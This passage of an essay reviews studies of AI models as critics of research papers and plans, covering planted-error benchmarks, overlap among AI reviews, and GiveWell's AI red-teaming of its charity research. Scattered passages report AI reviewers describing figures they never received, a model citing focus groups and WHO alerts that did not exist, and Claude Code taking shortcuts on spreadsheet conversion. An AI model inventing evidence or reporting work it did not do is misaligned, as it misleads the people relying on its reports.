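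The method also partly explains the low rates. Before scoring, a model removed objections that were tentative or open to interpretation, and the judges could call an objection ambiguous, which did not count as false. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, and the judges called three of them clearly false. The other objections may still have been trivial. Objections about mathematics were the least reliable. The judges found 30% of them false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections.

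Some objections counted as false alarms may be correct. In Rust's experiment, the most common complaint about unaltered papers, including papers in *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, was that the results did not adequately support the conclusions. Published papers sometimes claim too much, and someone would have to read each one to decide whether the complaint is justified.

### Flaws of reasoning

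An inadequate method of randomisation is an error whatever the trial concludes. Flaws in reasoning are harder to spot because each statement can look reasonable on its own, even when one doesn't properly support another. Scores on tests of flawed reasoning are lower, although most come from older or weaker models than Rust's.

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite passages in papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference so that one of each paper's main claims no longer held, then filtered out trivial changes. This produced 713 altered papers. Five models then had to list the passages most likely to contain the error. GPT-5 did best, including the error in its top ten passages 39.1% of the time and in its top three 19.2% of the time. With ten passages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the error 21.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.8%. These results are from late 2025, and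 the companies have since replaced all three models.

A reader who used GPT-5 in this way would have checked ten passages per paper and still missed the fatal error in most papers. Human reviewers also do badly. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted.

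In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych altered the logic of papers, asked AI critics for ordinary reviews, and measured whether the reviews paid more attention to the paper's soundness, a fairly indirect test. *ProReviewer* (2026) uses 115 of the altered papers in a more direct test, in which a critic succeeds only if it lists the error among the paper's weaknesses. Three systems running on a large open model, Qwen3.5-397B, found 15% to 21% of the errors. The ProReviewer system, built on a much smaller model, found 27%.

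The three Qwen systems found only 9% or 10% of the errors that altered a finding, compared with 16% to 26% of those that altered a result and 20% to 27% of those that altered a conclusion. The 115 papers were divided among three types of error, so each percentage is based on a few dozen cases and the order could easily change in a larger test. ProReviewer's failures are more informative. Most came from overlooking inconsistent numbers, confusing cause and effect, or noticing an error while reading but leaving it out of the review. The 2008 experiment drew a similar complaint, that reviewers may have noticed more than they wrote down.

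Xi and colleagues describe an earlier test by Liu and Shah in which GPT-4 did poorly on 13 flawed papers when asked for a review but better when asked for errors. Testing a model only by requesting a review may therefore understate what it can find. The gap between Rust's high scores and the low scores for reasoning flaws probably has several causes, including the models, the wording of the request, and the fact that trials come with a list of things that can go wrong.

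*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers failed to detect verified errors, gave papers inflated scores and described figures they had not received. When given the real figures, the reviewers gave slightly higher scores and found fewer errors.

A critic might also detect an inserted error easily, without understanding the argument, because it fits awkwardly with the surrounding text. *Beyond Imitation* describes 1,164 contradictions that a model inserted into 257 conference papers. People checked 50 of them and judged that 34% did not follow smoothly from the neighbouring sentences. But only 8% sounded obviously AI-written, so style alone would not have revealed most of them.

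Papers withdrawn by their authors contain real errors instead of artificial ones. Xi and colleagues point out that withdrawal notes are often too vague to identify the error, and that many withdrawn papers were never peer reviewed and may contain other errors. Another team went through such papers by hand and collected 91 clearly described errors from 83 papers, a reliable but slow method. Withdrawn papers are also a biased sample, because somebody had to notice an error in each one.

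### How deep a planted error can go

*Beyond Imitation* offers a rare measure of depth. A model mapped each paper's argument, linking the main claims to secondary claims, evidence and details of the method. The researchers then planted contradictions at different distances from a main claim, and AI reviewers found the nearer ones more often. This would be encouraging if it showed that the reviewers recognised that an error in a main claim matters more than one in a minor setting, but the central errors might just have been easier to notice. Papers usually repeat their main claims in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so a contradiction there conflicts with several passages, while a changed detail may conflict with only one.

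Researchers must know what an error is to score an answer, so all these tests are limited to errors they can identify and, when planting them, write into the text. Zubeldia and colleagues left out missing controls, inadequate experiments and questions of interpretation and significance, because these generally lack a clear right answer. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer*, James Zou, a Stanford researcher who helped organise an experimental conference with AI authors and reviewers, considers AI strongest on inconsistencies that someone can check and weaker on a paper's novelty or significance.

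A false premise that the document never states is harder still to plant. The plan to hand out free water filters, for example, may depend on households not already boiling their water but never mention boiling. Its figures can add up, its sources can be accurate and its conclusion can follow from what it says. To find the error, a critic would have to work out what must be true for the plan to succeed and then look for evidence outside the document. Finding a reversed conclusion or a faulty total requires neither step.

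The citation errors in astrophysics come closest to this situation, because the text can look consistent while the fact that refutes it is in another paper. Models missed these errors more often than any other kind. Skepthical more than doubled GPT-5.5's score on them, partly because it always read the cited papers. Instructing a critic to list a plan's unstated premises and look up each one might help similarly, but this is a guess, because the critic would first have to notice each premise, whereas with a citation it already knows where to look.

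These tests also give no credit for finding a flaw that nobody planted. Xi and colleagues chose peer-reviewed papers partly because a model that found a genuine error instead of the planted one would lose marks. In an unaltered paper, a real flaw that no one has yet described would at first look like a possible false alarm, like the complaints about unsupported conclusions in leading medical journals. Someone who knows the subject would then have to decide whether the model was right, so testing for new flaws still depends on expert judgement.

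AI critics can sometimes find such flaws, as Gemini 3.0 Pro did with the wireless health patch in the study by Kim and colleagues. But Gemini only had to notice that the authors' code contradicted their claim, not identify an unstated assumption.

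## Overlap among AI critics

The tests with known errors scored AI critics one at a time. An AI review costs about a dollar, so a user can run several. How much the extra reviews help depends on how often the critics miss the same flaws.

### What more critics can add

Suppose a plan contains one serious flaw and each critic has a 40% chance of missing it. If three critics' errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. If the three always raise the same objections, that chance is 40%.

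Real critics are probably somewhere in between. Suppose that every critic misses the same 25% of serious flaws, and that each independently misses 20% of the rest. One critic still misses 40% of flaws (25%, plus a fifth of the other 75%), but extra critics can reduce only the 15% that comes from independent misses.

| Number of critics | All miss the flaw, if independent | All miss it, with a shared blind spot | All miss it, if identical |
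|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 28% | 40% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 25.6% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 25.0% | 40% |

When AI critics share a blind spot, the second critic helps a good deal, the third helps a little, and the next seven hardly help at all. If the fourth critic repeats what the first three wrote, a reader cannot easily tell whether the list of objections is complete or the critics share a blind spot.

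Kim and colleagues found that, on the referees' best objections, adding a second and third AI critic brought roughly three-fifths of the improvement that independent critics would have brought. Pairs of AI objections made the same criticism 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of referee objections.

### Several AI reviews of one paper

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, randomly chose 60 papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference and had AI reviewers running on GPT-5.1 or Claude write new reviews from the PDFs. They converted every review into an embedding and measured how similar the reviews of each paper were. The average similarity was 0.882 for the AI reviews and 0.811 for the actual ICLR reviews. The gap is large, about one and a half times the typical variation between papers. Because the AI figure averages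 over all the AI reviews, it does not show whether two runs of one model are more alike than a GPT review and a Claude review.

An embedding reflects a text's subject, vocabulary and phrasing, so two reviews can have similar embeddings because they raise the same objections or because they share a style. Comparisons between reviews of different papers suggest that style matters a lot. GPT-5.1's reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.646, compared with 0.470 for human reviews. That gap is more than twice the gap between AI and human reviews of the same paper, and shared objections cannot explain it, because the papers were different. Claude's reviews of different papers were less alike than GPT-5.1's, at 0.553.

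Stock questions explain part of the overlap. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers, while the most common phrases in ICLR's own reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. To check whether the similarity came only from summaries and praise, Baumann and colleagues repeated the analysis on the weaknesses and questions alone, and the gap between AI and human reviews grew. This makes it more likely that the critics were raising similar points, but stock questions appear in those same sections, so the check cannot distinguish similar wording from similar content.

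The effect was smaller in reviews that people submitted to a conference. A detection company labelled 21% of ICLR's 75,800 reviews for 2026 as fully AI-generated. The average similarity between these reviews, across different papers, was 0.486, compared with 0.467 for the others. Reviewers use different models and write their own prompts, which may keep their reviews more varied than those in the experiment. Some of the other reviews were also written with help from AI.

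The AI reviewers agreed on scores too. Their scores correlated at 0.49 with one another and only 0.15 with those of human reviewers. Despite this agreement, average AI scores predicted ICLR's decisions less well than average human scores did. Human scores ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one about 82% of the time, compared with about 71% for AI scores. The comparison favours the human scores somewhat, because most papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones to average.

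Gusev notes that *Do AI reviewers converge?* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI-generated reviews were more similar to one another than human reviews were.

Goyal, Parmar and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing repeated runs of one critic in *ScholarPeer*. They ran each of several reviewing systems three times on the same papers and calculated a diversity score, 1 minus the average similarity of the three reviews. Human reviews scored 0.43. A single model with one prompt (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Pro) scored between 0.21 and 0.23. Four smaller models that their developers had trained on reviews scored 0.01 or 0.02, which means they wrote almost the same review each time.

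This score has the same weakness as the measure used by Baumann and colleagues. Three human reviews come from three people with different writing styles, while three runs of a model share one style, so style probably explains some of the difference between 0.43 and 0.23. A critic that invented a different error on every run would also score as very diverse, so a high score is not always good.

### Overlap in reviews that conferences received

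Gusev's study avoids this problem by counting objections. It also shows what happened at real conferences as reviewers adopted AI.

To match objections across reviews, GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, first read each review separately and listed every problem that would need its own fix, with a quotation from the review and a one-sentence paraphrase. In a second step, it received only the lists for all the reviews of one paper and grouped objections about the same problem with the same part of the paper. Two complaints about missing comparisons counted as separate problems if they named different methods, and the model had to keep objections apart if it was unsure.

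The first step is reliable, since the model's quotations overlapped with 96.7% of the objections that people had marked in 218 journal reviews. Nobody has checked the grouping against human judgement, so Gusev compared it with the majority vote of three other models. About 84% of the links GPT-6 Luna made between objections were also in the majority's groups, and it found 78% of the majority's links. Errors that all four models share would not show up in this comparison. Gusev discloses that two AI models wrote the study's code and text.

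The table gives the results for ICLR, whose 2027 reviews became public in November 2026. Overlap here means the overlap coefficient, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the length of the shorter list. MELD, a detection program, flagged reviews as AI-written or AI-edited.

| ICLR year | Reviews flagged as AI | Average overlap of two reviews | Problems two reviews share | New problems a third review adds |
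|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.1% | 10.8% | 0.49 | 6.17 |
| 2025 | 17.8% | 9.1% | 0.45 | 6.38 |
| 2026 | 44.6% | 12.0% | 0.61 | 6.12 |
| 2027 | 62.7% | 21.3% | 1.10 | 5.46 |

Only the last two rows are directly comparable, because they use reviews from the discussion period, before reviewers had finished revising them, while the earlier rows use final reviews. Overlap rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027, a large change after years of stability. Even so, a paper with three reviews received 19.0 distinct objections in 2027, down only slightly from 19.9. Reviews contained about 7.3 objections each in 2027, and three-quarters of what a third reviewer wrote was still new, compared with 85% the year before.

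To test whether AI contributed to the change, Gusev compared reviews of the same paper. Two reviews that MELD flagged overlapped more than two that it did not, by 3.0 percentage points in 2024–2025 and 4.5 points in 2026–2027. Gusev found a similar gap of 5.4 points across five groups of scientific journals. Comparing reviews of the same paper matters because weak papers, whose flaws are obvious, might receive both more overlapping reviews and more AI-written ones.

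A model judge might also match two reviews more readily when both are written in the same AI style. Gusev tested this on 600 papers reviewed before ChatGPT existed. GPT-6 Luna rewrote two human reviews of each paper while keeping their points. Polishing the language raised the overlap by 0.5 points, and rewriting the reviews from an outline raised it by 0.9 points. Other estimates of the second effect were as high as 1.5 points, still no more than half of the smaller gap. Wording can therefore explain only part of the extra overlap, and the rest probably comes from the objections themselves.

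MELD may also be flagging reviewers who write in a formulaic way and raise the usual complaints with or without AI. To check, Gusev took reviews from 2020 to 2023 and treated the 45% with the highest MELD scores as if the program had flagged them. Those reviews overlapped no more than the others, and in 2020 they overlapped less.

Gusev then divided the 9.3-point rise between 2026 and 2027 into two parts. Overlap between two unflagged reviews rose 3.7 points, from 10.8% to 14.5%. If overlap had risen that much for every pair of reviews, overall overlap would also have risen 3.7 points, so the other 5.6 points are associated with flagged reviews.

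The growing number of flagged reviews explains little of that second part. MELD flagged both reviews in 21.3% of pairs in 2026 and 40.4% in 2027, but this would have raised the average overlap by only about 0.6 points if each kind of pair had kept its 2026 overlap. Most of the rise came from greater overlap within each kind of pair, especially between two flagged reviews, where it went from 14.1% to 27.5%. AI-assisted reviews seem to have become much more alike in a single year. Newer models may be the reason, since Ghosh and colleagues found that they draw heavily on appendices, but Gusev cannot tell which models the reviewers used.

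Gusev rightly does not claim that AI caused any of this. Reviewers chose whether to use AI, and those who did may differ from those who did not in experience, effort or time. Comparing reviews of the same paper removes differences between papers but not between reviewers. MELD also flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a model had only polished, so a flag does not show that a model chose the objections. A reviewer can also take objections from a model and write them up in their own words, which no text detector would detect. Some of the 3.7-point rise among unflagged reviews might come from this, so the effect of AI could be larger or smaller than the 5.6 points.

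A randomised trial would settle whether using language models changes how much reviews overlap. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* describes one at the ICML conference in 2026, where organisers randomly assigned reviewers to a rule that banned language models or one that allowed limited use. Allowing limited use made reviews 5.5% to 7% longer and hardly changed scores or decisions. But the public records do not show which rule applied to each review, so Gusev could not compare overlap under the two rules.

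Gusev also tested the whole-review method that Baumann and colleagues used. By that method, the similarity of ICLR reviews of the same paper rose every year from 2020 to 2026 and barely moved in 2027. Shared problems, however, were rarer in 2024 than in 2020 and increased most in 2027. Embeddings therefore seem to measure, at least in part, something other than repeated objections. This weakens the 0.882 and 0.811 figures as evidence of shared blind spots, though Kim and colleagues counted shared criticisms directly and found a larger difference between AI and human critics.

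### Why AI critics converge

The explanation with the most direct evidence is that the critics have the same instructions. In 2023, ICLR's review form had a separate field asking about clarity, quality, novelty and reproducibility. When Gusev deleted the text in that field and recounted, overlap fell by 1.1 points. Deleting a different field from the 2024 reviews lowered it by only 0.2. If one field on a form can make human referees repeat one another, a detailed prompt is likely to have a stronger effect on models, which follow instructions more literally. Kim and colleagues gave their three AI critics the same prompt, which may explain some of the repetition they found.

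Shared training data is harder to test, because companies do not publish what their models learn from. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested one version of this idea in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*. They trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023 and had it review the 2024 papers. They then trained it further on mixtures of those AI reviews and the official ones, and had each resulting model review 2,000 other papers three times. The average distance between two reviews of the same paper, where 0 means identical, fell steadily as the share of AI reviews rose.

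| Share of AI reviews in the further training | Average distance between reviews of one paper |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.159 |
| 33% | 0.153 |
| 66% | 0.147 |
| 100% | 0.142 |

In one example, the model trained only on official reviews made four different criticisms of a video-generation paper, including that it lacked a comparison with a rival method. The model trained only on AI reviews wrote twice that the paper's method combined existing ones and repeated that the results were "not convincing enough".

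The effect is consistent but modest, about 11% across the table. The measure again mixes wording with content. The experiment used one small model, so it does not show how much of the similarity between GPT and Claude comes from shared data. It does suggest that the problem could grow, because reviews like those MELD flagged at ICLR are public and companies may train on them.

Developers also tune their models towards answers people prefer, usually by having raters compare responses and training the model to write more like the ones they choose. If raters everywhere like similar answers, different companies' models should become more alike. Gusev cites research by Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, who found that models' outputs are narrower than their training data. Some narrowing therefore happens afterwards, so shared data cannot be the whole explanation. But none of these studies compares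 a model's objections before and after tuning, so this cause is plausible but untested for critics.

The best-known evidence that models from different companies give similar answers comes from creative writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor involving time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They argued that such convergence threatens human creativity and that fixing it would require changes in training.

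Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and disagreed with much of this. They found one dominant answer and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 responses, while the weaver was only the fourth most common comparison, at 13.6%. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried. They also objected to the measurement. Jiang and colleagues had shown that answers to the same prompt were much more similar than answers to different prompts, as one would expect. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs still passed the threshold that Jiang and colleagues had used for near-identical answers.

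Some of the original effect survives. Pairs of answers to the same prompt passed the threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, and an answer that 15 models from three companies give four times out of five is a shared habit by any measure. However, many people would also compare time to a river, and neither study collected answers from people.

In the newer data, most of the rare metaphors came from responses that offered several options. Among the responses that committed to a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and 26 of the 37 comparisons never appeared. If AI critics behave similarly, asking for the most serious objection in ten separate runs may produce only one or two different objections, while asking for ten different objections in a single run would produce some beyond the most common one. The later objections in that list may be worse.

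### Attempts to restore diversity

Mixing models from different companies is the easiest remedy. It probably helps, because the GPT and Claude reviewers in the study by Baumann and colleagues had noticeably different levels of repetition, and Gusev cites work showing that the content of criticism varies between model families. But the three critics in the study by Kim and colleagues came from different companies and still repeated one another. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compares reviews of the same ICLR papers by models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all given the same instructions. The models' reviews shared several main themes with the human reviews, but they criticized missing comparisons with other methods more often and computing costs less often. A panel of all three companies' models would therefore still have underweighted costs. None of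 these studies measures whether a second run of one model adds less than a first run of another company's model.

Another approach is to give each critic a different role or different material. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) describes a system that picks several reviewers with different specialisms from a large pool. Each one reviews the whole paper without seeing the others' comments, and the system groups and ranks the comments only after all the reviews are complete. Work on generating ideas gives some support for keeping the critics apart. According to a summary of *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLMs*, models that share context and respond to one another's answers end up with nearly the same output, even if they start from different prompts or are different models. Letting AI critics discuss a document before they write down their objections therefore risks making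 those objections alike, although a discussion afterwards could still help remove false ones.

There is less evidence that different reading material makes critics more diverse. Goyal and colleagues gave several reviewing systems a web search tool, so that each run could find different papers. Diversity scores rose by only 0 to 0.04, compared with a gap of about 0.2 between a single model and human reviewers. The runs may have searched for similar things, since they all had the same task and document. Assigning critics different sources, such as a project's budget for one and evaluations of similar projects for another, might have a larger effect, but the experiment did not test this.

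ScholarPeer, Goyal and colleagues' system, reviews a paper in stages. It summarises the paper's claims and evidence, searches the literature, writes a short history of the field, and looks for rival methods and datasets that the paper omits. It then asks and answers its own sceptical questions about novelty and technical soundness before writing the review. Its diversity score was 0.31, compared with 0.20 to 0.26 for the other systems that used general-purpose models and 0.43 for human reviewers. ScholarPeer's score is about two-fifths of the way from that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it runs on, to that of the human reviewers.

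Goyal and colleagues suggest that small differences early in each run, such as which papers the search finds, lead to different questions later. They did not test this. When they removed parts of the system one at a time, they measured the effect on a model judge's preferences, not on diversity. The extra variety does not seem to have lowered quality, since the judge preferred ScholarPeer's reviews to those of Gemini 3.1 Pro alone in 73% of comparisons, and experts in a small blind test also preferred ScholarPeer to its rivals. But the diversity score does not show that the different reviews contain different correct objections.

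Some attempts to reduce overlap change the model's behaviour directly. Ho and colleagues used activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it writes, to make a model trained on AI reviews behave more like one trained on official reviews. The steered model's reviews of different papers became slightly more varied. But its three reviews of the same paper, the relevant case for a panel reading one document, became more alike, and the average distance between them fell from 0.142 to 0.132.

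Changing the wording of the prompt may do more. Jiang and colleagues tested a different method of randomly choosing each word, found that it barely reduced the similarity between answers, and concluded that remedies outside training were inadequate. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that this result showed only that one technique had failed, and found that prompting reliably increased the diversity of answers. Their measure was also based on embeddings, and the task was not criticism, but asking a second critic for objections that the first did not raise takes little effort.

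A weaker critic can improve a panel more than a stronger one if its misses are independent of the others'. In the constructed example, two models with a shared blind spot together miss 28% of serious flaws, and adding a third model of the same kind lowers that to 25.6%. Adding instead a person who is a much weaker critic, missing 60% of flaws, but whose misses are independent of the models', lowers it to 16.8%. This result depends on the person thinking independently, and a reviewer who begins by asking a model what is wrong with the document may have the same blind spot.

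## GiveWell's use of AI to criticise its own research

The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates how much good health programmes in low- and middle-income countries do per dollar and recommends grants to the most cost-effective. It says its staff spend more than 70,000 hours a year on research that directs hundreds of millions of dollars. For each kind of programme, it publishes a report and a cost-effectiveness model, a spreadsheet that combines estimates of what the programme costs, how many people it reaches and how many deaths it prevents.

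In 2025 GiveWell asked AI models to "red team" this research, meaning to look for ways it could be wrong. The researchers who judged the objections worked on the programmes themselves, so they knew which problems the spreadsheets already allowed for. Unlike an outside rater, they could tell whether an objection was new to GiveWell. But they were also judging criticism of their own work, which may have made them quicker to dismiss it.

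### The procedure

GiveWell began by giving an AI model a published report and asking for criticisms. Many of the criticisms repeated concerns that the report already discussed, made academic points that did not affect the cost-effectiveness estimate, or exaggerated speculative problems. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes the longer procedure that GiveWell developed between May and September 2025.

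The team first used the Deep Research mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT 5 Pro, which searches the web, to write a 15-to-20-page summary of the academic literature on a programme. Staff then gave an AI critic this summary, GiveWell's own report, and internal material such as grant documents and transcripts of calls with experts. They prompted the critic to write 20 to 30 objections without filtering them, check whether the report already covered each one, and estimate how much each would change the programme's cost-effectiveness. The critic then picked the 15 best on novelty and impact and stated its confidence in each. GiveWell's researchers read the list and decided which objections to investigate. Collecting the material and running the prompts took about 15 minutes of staff time per report, and reading the results took about an hour.

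The prompt also listed categories to cover, such as the quality of the evidence and implementation problems, and asked what someone from the target community would say about why the programme would fail. GiveWell developed these instructions by trial and error and does not know which helped. The team also tried Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but felt that ChatGPT 5 Pro gave the most consistently useful objections. All three models are now more than a year old.

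### What the AI found

GiveWell ran the procedure on six programmes. The table shows how many objections its researchers thought worth pursuing, and how many of those GiveWell had not considered before.

| Programme | Objections | Worth pursuing | Worth pursuing and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | about 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treatment of acute malnutrition | about 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening and treatment | about 15 | 3 | 2 |
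| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Preventive malaria drugs for children | three separate runs | 3 | 0 |
| Insecticide-treated bed nets | about 15 | 3 | 1 |

Excluding the malaria drugs, which had three runs, 14 of about 85 objections (16%) were worth pursuing, and 6 (7%) were also new. Scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues passed 50% to 60% of AI objections to research papers. GiveWell's researchers were stricter, rejecting objections that the spreadsheets already dealt with or that seemed unlikely to affect the final estimate. Their prompt also asked for 15 objections, three times Kim and colleagues' limit.

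**Water chlorination.** Chlorine kills germs in drinking water, and GiveWell has funded dispensers that let people add it to the water they collect. The AI's only new objection worth pursuing was that the programme may prevent fewer deaths in flood years, because heavy rain washes soil into water and suspended soil makes chlorine less effective. GiveWell found research that supports this mechanism, but had not verified the AI's claim that none of the trials behind GiveWell's estimates took place during severe floods. If some did, their results already include part of the effect and the objection is weaker.

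GiveWell had already planned to look into the other three objections, although they did not appear in the documents it gave the AI. Free dispensers might make local officials less willing to invest in piped water. The spreadsheet records only whether water contains chlorine, but the effect depends on the concentration and how long the chlorine has to work, and people dislike the taste of high doses. Chlorine can also react with organic matter in water to form compounds that may cause cancer or harm pregnancies.

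GiveWell treats such rediscoveries as evidence that the AI can find real problems. When it shared the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader suggested that the AI might have learned these concerns from GiveWell's own writing online. Brendan Phillips, a GiveWell researcher, replied that GiveWell had not published them. But others had published at least one, since the World Health Organization's drinking-water guidelines discuss the harmful compounds. The rediscoveries therefore show that an AI critic can gather concerns that experts already have, which is useful to a team that has not yet consulted the experts.

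Treating syphilis in pregnancy protects both mother and child. GiveWell had directed almost $30 million to such programmes by October 2025, much less than to its largest malaria programmes, and had not fully reviewed the literature. There were two new objections. The first was that where few women have syphilis, an imperfect test would lead to a lot of unnecessary treatment. If 2% of 1,000 pregnant women were infected and the test wrongly gave a positive result to 5% of the rest, it would flag 49 healthy women and at most 20 infected ones. GiveWell had assumed that tests would perform about as well as in the original studies, and had not worked out the effects of false positives in different places. The second objection was that substandard or fake drugs could make treatment less effective. GiveWell expected this effect to be modest but admitted that it had spent too little time on the question.

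Another AI objection was that few of the women's male partners might receive treatment, with citations to studies in which fewer than 20% attended. GiveWell already knew of this problem but had not looked closely at the data. Its 2022 estimate that 32% of treated women would be reinfected before their next birth may be too low if more than 80% of partners go untreated. The AI literature search found syphilis studies that GiveWell had not seen, but missed others that GiveWell found in its own later review.

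Bed nets are one of the programmes GiveWell has studied most, and it has directed more than $380 million to them since 2014. The AI rarely raised anything GiveWell's researchers had not considered. They already knew of two of the three objections worth pursuing, that laboratory tests of the insecticide may not predict how well nets work in villages and that heat in shipping containers may weaken the insecticide. The new objection was that better housing might explain some of the fall in malaria that GiveWell attributes to nets.

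GiveWell found the housing objection plausible but could not say whether it would raise or lower the estimate. Nets may prevent more bites in poor houses, or they may protect people more completely in good ones, where fewer mosquitoes get in. The objection also falls under GiveWell's existing concern that conditions today differ from those in the trials. In the main analysis it relies on, 18 of 23 studies predate 2000. GiveWell's spreadsheet already includes a general adjustment for such differences.

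The table gives only weak support to GiveWell's conclusion that the AI works better on less-studied programmes. The AI found two new problems with the syphilis research and one with the bed-net research, a difference that could easily be chance. The conclusion rests more on the researchers' impression of the lists as a whole. Phillips adds that an AI critic helps most when other people have studied a programme thoroughly and GiveWell has not. This is also consistent with the malaria vaccine case, where the AI had little published research to search.

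The deepest objection concerned malnutrition, where GiveWell estimated the benefit of treatment by comparing children's weight before and after it. Children enter a programme when their weight is especially low, partly because of chance fluctuations and measurement error, so some would have gained weight without treatment. This effect, called regression to the mean, is a standard problem with before-and-after comparisons. GiveWell agreed that it probably inflates the estimate and is looking for other ways to model treatment. The spreadsheet leaves out benefits such as antibiotics and medical referrals, which could offset some of the error.

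### Sound concerns with invented evidence

Some of the AI's evidence did not exist. For the concern about piped water, it cited 2024 focus groups in Kenya and Malawi. The AI could not substantiate this when GiveWell's researchers asked, and a quick search of the literature found no such groups. The same happened with World Health Organization alerts about benzathine penicillin, the drug that treats syphilis.

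A concern can be worth investigating even when the AI invented the evidence for it. GiveWell thinks dispensers could plausibly delay piped water, and it plans to ask local officials about this because even a two-year delay could do significant harm. Readers of such a list therefore have to judge each concern separately from its evidence. Discarding every objection with a false citation would have meant missing this one, and trusting the citation would have made the case for it seem much stronger than it was.

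A forum reader complained that the AI had given no sources for the flooding objection, which made it harder to check. Phillips explained that demanding many citations at the start had made the objections worse, so researchers asked for sources only when an objection seemed credible. This worked for malaria vaccines, where the AI objected that the vaccine might protect less well against strains that differ from the one it targets. The objection was unfamiliar to the researchers, and they asked the AI for fuller reasoning and sources. A 2015 study supports the premise, with 50% protection against matching parasites and 33% against others, but GiveWell has not heard malaria experts treat this difference as a major concern.

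The AI's estimates of impact were also unreliable. It often wrote, without a solid basis, that a problem could reduce cost-effectiveness by, for example, 15% to 25%. GiveWell suspects the models could not work with its spreadsheets. Phillips says the most complex of these often have more than 1,500 lines and 10 tabs. When he tried to have Anthropic's Claude Code convert them into databases, it took shortcuts or ran out of working memory.

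The procedure used the AI's estimates of impact to choose its final 15 objections, so if those estimates were guesses, the AI may have discarded better objections than some of those it kept. People who can work with the spreadsheet can calculate the impact instead of guessing. *An Examination of GiveWell's Water Quality Intervention Cost*, an outside critique of the chlorination estimates, made five findings and entered the corrections in a copy of GiveWell's spreadsheet. These corrections lowered the estimate for dispensers by 23% and barely changed the one for chlorination in pipes.

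The AI also criticised data sources and methods that GiveWell does not use. This resembles the complaint that AI reviewers ignore what a scientific field accepts as normal, but here the AI lacked knowledge about a single organisation, and some of that knowledge was only in spreadsheets it could not read.

### Time per useful objection

In its 2025 tests, GiveWell estimated that about 15% of the AI's objections were useful. By December 2025 its informal impression was that newer models had raised this to about 30%, mainly because they made up less and understood GiveWell's research better. It had not repeated the tests systematically.

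If staff spend 75 minutes on a list of 15 objections and 15% are useful, they find 2.25 useful objections, or one every 33 minutes. If 30% are useful, they find 4.5, or one every 17 minutes. New objections took longer to find, at about an hour each. The five programmes with a single run produced six of them in 375 minutes of staff time.

An expert who sorts 15 objections in an hour spends only four minutes on each. That is enough time to recognise a familiar point or a misunderstanding, but not to find out whether a new concern is right. GiveWell would have to interview officials to learn whether dispensers delay piped water, for instance. The expert's knowledge also makes the sorting faster. Someone new to bed nets could not dismiss 12 of 15 objections in under an hour, because they would not know which ones the spreadsheet already covered.

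A forum reader asked whether the researchers would have done better to spend the time reading the literature. Phillips said that GiveWell had not rigorously compared the two uses of time. He thought the AI was worth using on less-studied subjects such as syphilis and family planning, but not on bed nets or vaccines. He expected a first pass by an AI to be worthwhile in almost all cases by the end of 2026.

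GiveWell did not expect the exercise to change its grants much. Even the four objections to chlorination that it wanted to investigate seemed unlikely to have a major effect on its assessment.

### The human exercise of 2023

Two years earlier, GiveWell's own staff had done the same job on its four top charities, which had received more than $1 billion on its recommendation. The charities provide preventive malaria drugs, bed nets, vitamin A supplements and cash payments to parents who have their infants vaccinated. According to GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024), about five staff worked full time for two weeks on each charity. Most had little experience of the programmes, which was meant to give them a fresh view. Another five to seven researchers who knew the programmes better answered their questions and assessed their arguments, and one to four outside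 experts commented on each charity.

The team found four mistakes that GiveWell should have caught already and ten areas that needed more work. GiveWell predicted that addressing them would lead it to make $5 million to $40 million of grants in 2024 that it would not otherwise have made, and to forgo a similar amount that it would have made. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* gives later estimates of about $37 million added and $20 million prevented, out of roughly $340 million.

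Most of this came from GiveWell's mistake of relying on a single source, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, for estimates of how many people die of a disease in each place. A United Nations estimate of malaria deaths among young children in Chad was about 2.5 times as high as the institute's. After comparing sources, GiveWell directed more than $29 million to malaria programmes in Chad and decided not to renew a bed-net campaign in the Nigerian state of Anambra, where it had overestimated the malaria burden.

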